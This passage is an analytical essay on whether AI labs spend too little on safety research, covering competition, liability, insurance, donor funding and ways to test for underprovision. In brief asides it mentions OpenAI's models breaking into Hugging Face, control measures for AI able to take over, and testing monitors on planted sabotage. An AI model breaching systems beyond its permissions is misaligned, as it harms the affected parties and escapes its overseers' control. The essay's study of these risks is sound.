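Capabilities spending can indirectly affect how much a lab should spend on safety. If more capable models double the danger that safety research can reduce, the next safety dollar is worth twice as much, and the best level in the example rises to $2 billion. If a lab's models became much more dangerous while its safety research stood still, there would be reason to suspect that it was spending too little on safety. But the spending ratio is a crude measure of that danger, because some capabilities work only makes models cheaper to run or more pleasant to use.

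A better argument for more spending starts from the benefits. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a post written to persuade people outside the effective altruism (EA) movement, adds concern for strangers to Jones's model of optimal spending. It uses foreign aid budgets to estimate how much people already pay to save lives abroad. Adding this concern raises the simplest estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

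The post also claims that a purely selfish person should give up 1 to 15% of their income for AI safety. That is true only if everyone else pays too, because one person's contribution barely changes the risk and a selfish person would rather let others pay. The figure is a guide to how much a government should raise through taxes, which are needed because people would otherwise free-ride.

### The case for underprovision

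Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety research has two features that often lead companies to invest too little: most of the cost comes before any results, and competitors can often use the results without paying. Trout thinks these spillovers are greatest for exploratory research, such as work on AI systems that are safe by design, and matter less for refinements to training with human feedback, which labs have already developed extensively for their products. Labs are therefore most likely to neglect the research that least resembles their product work.

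Labs may find it even harder to earn revenue from the benefits to the public. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. A lab that prevents a catastrophe may never know that it did, and it can't charge the people it protected.

Competition adds to the problem, because researchers and chips assigned to safety can't help a lab keep up with its rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

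The signatories have experienced the pressure themselves, and few companies' leaders admit in public that competition limits their caution. But the statement is about the speed of development, not safety budgets. A lab can hire 50 more safety researchers without falling far behind, so the statement is much better evidence about pauses than about small increases in safety spending. Executives may also prefer to blame competition for choices that were partly their own.

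Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. The labs will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that investment.

Long before these sums were at stake, OpenAI's charter raised a similar concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter and proposes that labs work together on safety research. In the example, joint funding quadrupled the four labs' spending, but only to a twenty-fifth of the best level.

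Researchers' accounts also suggest that safety research is underprovided. Several people said that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its Superalignment team's requests for compute. Researchers interviewed for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said that safety was falling behind as the leading companies raced to build more capable systems. But capabilities teams also want more chips, so these accounts don't establish that safety projects were the better use of them.

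Trout also cites a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which used two versions of a question about whether safety research should have higher priority. When the examples of safety research included work on biased AI decisions, about as many respondents wanted more safety research as in the other version, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The result suggests that respondents see a greater need for other safety research than for work on bias, but it doesn't measure how much either kind would achieve.

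### Rewards from customers, staff and courts

The example assumes that a lab receives only 1% of the benefit, but the true share must be far higher for much safety work. Trout expects fierce competition to produce plenty of research on hallucinations, because businesses will pay for a model that doesn't present false statements as fact.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how such rewards reach a lab. The lab sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the AI gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers and the lab is not liable. But the lab can charge more for a safer model, because the price each agency negotiates depends on how much the model is worth to it.

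In Tsoy's model, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition here increases spending on safety. The lab may still invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the model shows at most that a lab can underinvest even in preventing accidents that its customers care about.

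The rewards for safety research may be growing. *Assessing the impact of safety work*, a forum post, argues that companies had little commercial reason to work on existential safety until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that they now have much more. Labs also need to please their researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top talent. This incentive could extend to research on catastrophic risks, because it depends on what researchers value rather than what customers notice. But the researchers with the most leverage may care more about a lab's public positions than its safety budget.

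Other people, including President Trump, see the threat of civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products, Mills reports. Liability works well for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. US agencies value preventing one death at $10 million, so a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for 150,000 deaths. Any further deaths would cost its shareholders nothing more, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

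Insurance runs out much sooner. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover and expects existing policies to exclude nuclear harm, war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. In 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt some AI start-ups, though Anthropic might have been able to raise more money. That liability would now be just over 1% of Anthropic's valuation, so the risk of bankruptcy is a much weaker reason for ignoring disasters of that size.

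Reputation also gives labs a reason to prevent disasters, but an accident at one lab would hurt the reputation of them all. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had run their reactors well. A lab that prevents an accident therefore protects its rivals too, so each lab is tempted to leave the expense to the others. The nuclear companies responded by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, may be the beginning of something similar but has a very long way to go.

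If all these rewards together raised the lab's share of the benefit from 1% to 10%, the lab in the example would spend $100 million, a tenth of the best level. The objection gives good reason to doubt that labs underprovide work on making chatbots reliable, because the buyers receive most of the benefit, but much less reason to doubt that they underprovide research on rare catastrophes.

### Whether more money would help

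Suppose the lab in the example ran out of good ideas after spending $10 million, and another dollar of spending would produce only 50 cents of benefit for everyone combined. Stopping there would be best for the world as well as the lab, even though outsiders received 99% of the benefit. A real lab could be in this position if few people had the necessary skills, so that a bigger budget mostly raised their pay, or if nobody knew how to make progress on the hardest problems.

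The models by Gan and Jones can't settle this, because each has to assume how productive the spending would be.

There is direct evidence that some researchers lack chips. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page says that many researchers outside the industry can't pursue advanced safety research because large models are expensive to run. The nonprofit offers them free use of a cluster with 80 A100 chips. An A100 has roughly a third of the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster is equivalent to about 25 H100s, while Anthropic's safety work was probably using at least 36,000 in July. More money would let the researchers on the cluster run more experiments almost immediately.

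However, more experiments do not necessarily reduce risk. The claim that more spending would lower the risk enough to justify its cost has the least evidence of any claim in the argument. Someone who accepts the rest of the public goods argument can still reasonably doubt that labs should spend much more.

### Safety research that adds to the danger

Safety research can also do harm, which Samuelson's condition counts as a negative benefit. If the next dollar lowers risk by an amount worth $10 but does $12 of harm by speeding up dangerous capabilities, the benefits sum to minus $2 and the lab should spend less. Work that advances both safety and capabilities, such as training with human feedback, could have this effect.

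*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, another forum post, describes a different way safety research could cause harm. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Cautious labs may act on safety concerns by turning down profitable contracts, which costs them revenue and investment. Reckless labs have financial reasons to reject even convincing safety research. If safety research mainly restrains cautious labs, it gives reckless ones a competitive advantage.

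That argument applies best to research that reveals dangers without offering a cheap remedy. A cheap method for making models safer reduces what a lab gives up by being cautious, and regulators can require reckless labs to use it. Governments may also respond to research that reveals a danger by restricting every lab.

Safety research might even do harm by preventing small accidents. *Assessing the impact of safety work* argues that accidents such as the Hugging Face breach make companies and governments take the risk more seriously. If researchers prevent these accidents without solving the underlying problem, a larger failure may come as a surprise. A visible safety team may also reassure the public more than its results justify.

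This is a reason to choose projects carefully, but a poor reason to do less safety research in general. The writer expects the harm to be slight, because small accidents would often prompt safety work anyway. The writer also exempts research on ambitious alignment methods and ways to verify treaties from this concern, and thinks good control measures will be very important once AI systems can take over. The effect on capabilities is harder to dismiss, because joint work is so common.

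### Whether outside funders can fill the gap

Samuelson's condition applies to total research, whoever pays for it. If donors and governments funded enough, the labs could spend nothing and the world would still have the right amount.

Donors may soon have far more to give. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic did so in November. KQED reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

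Most of this money may go to other causes. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about the upper estimate of the four labs' spending. Outside money has already paid for important work. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which operates on a $36 million grant. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate the Hugging Face breach.

But this funding could disappear just when labs cut their own safety spending. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who commented on a draft got an estimate of 10% from Claude, but said their own guess would have been higher. Even if the money lasts, it may not buy outside researchers access to the labs' unreleased models.

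Outside funding can also replace a lab's own spending. The lab in the example would spend $10 million by itself. If a donor paid for $4 million of the same research, another dollar of research would be worth less to the lab, so it would spend only $6 million. The first $10 million of donations would therefore add nothing to the total. Each dollar after that would raise the total by a dollar, but donors would have to pay the entire $1 billion to reach the best level.

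*Assessing the impact of safety work* makes much the same argument and advises donors against funding projects that a lab might produce within a few months anyway. It suggests that displacing work that labs would have done probably has not mattered much so far, because labs had little commercial reason to do it, but will matter more if their incentives keep getting stronger. For now, donors can probably do the most good by paying for research that labs have no commercial reason to fund.

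### Better evidence than a ratio

A record of the projects that labs reject would be a more direct test of underprovision, because the best rejected project is roughly what a lab would have funded with its next dollar. Independent reviewers could judge what funded and rejected proposals would each achieve, without knowing which were which. If the best rejected safety proposals looked clearly worth their cost, the lab would be underproviding safety research, however large its safety share. If all the rejected safety proposals looked weak, a small share would be much less worrying.

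The reviewers would need to include people who don't work on safety, since specialists tend to overrate their own field. They would also need to ask researchers how they would use twice the compute, to find good ideas that nobody had proposed.

Grant programmes could measure what an added dollar achieves. Both Thinking Machines Lab and the Center for AI Safety take applications for computing resources. If either had more good applicants than it could support, it could choose among the borderline ones by lottery and compare the winners' results with the losers' a year later. It could judge a new monitoring method by how much planted sabotage the method catches, since a count of papers is a poor guide to risk. If the losers did just as well, a lack of compute was not what held them back. A lottery for $50,000 grants would measure the effect of added funding at that scale, but not what another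 $1 billion would achieve inside a lab.

Changes in outside funding would show whether labs treat donors' money as a substitute for their own. If donors gave an extra $100 million for interpretability research and the labs then cut their own spending on it by $80 million, total spending would rise by only $20 million, and the labs would be behaving much like the one in the example. If the labs cut nothing, their budgets must depend on something other than the total amount of research, such as competition for staff or a real commitment to safety. Researchers would need data on each lab's spending by subject before and after the change, including subjects where donations stayed the same, for comparison. A crash in AI share prices would be a poor test because labs and donors would lose money at the same time.
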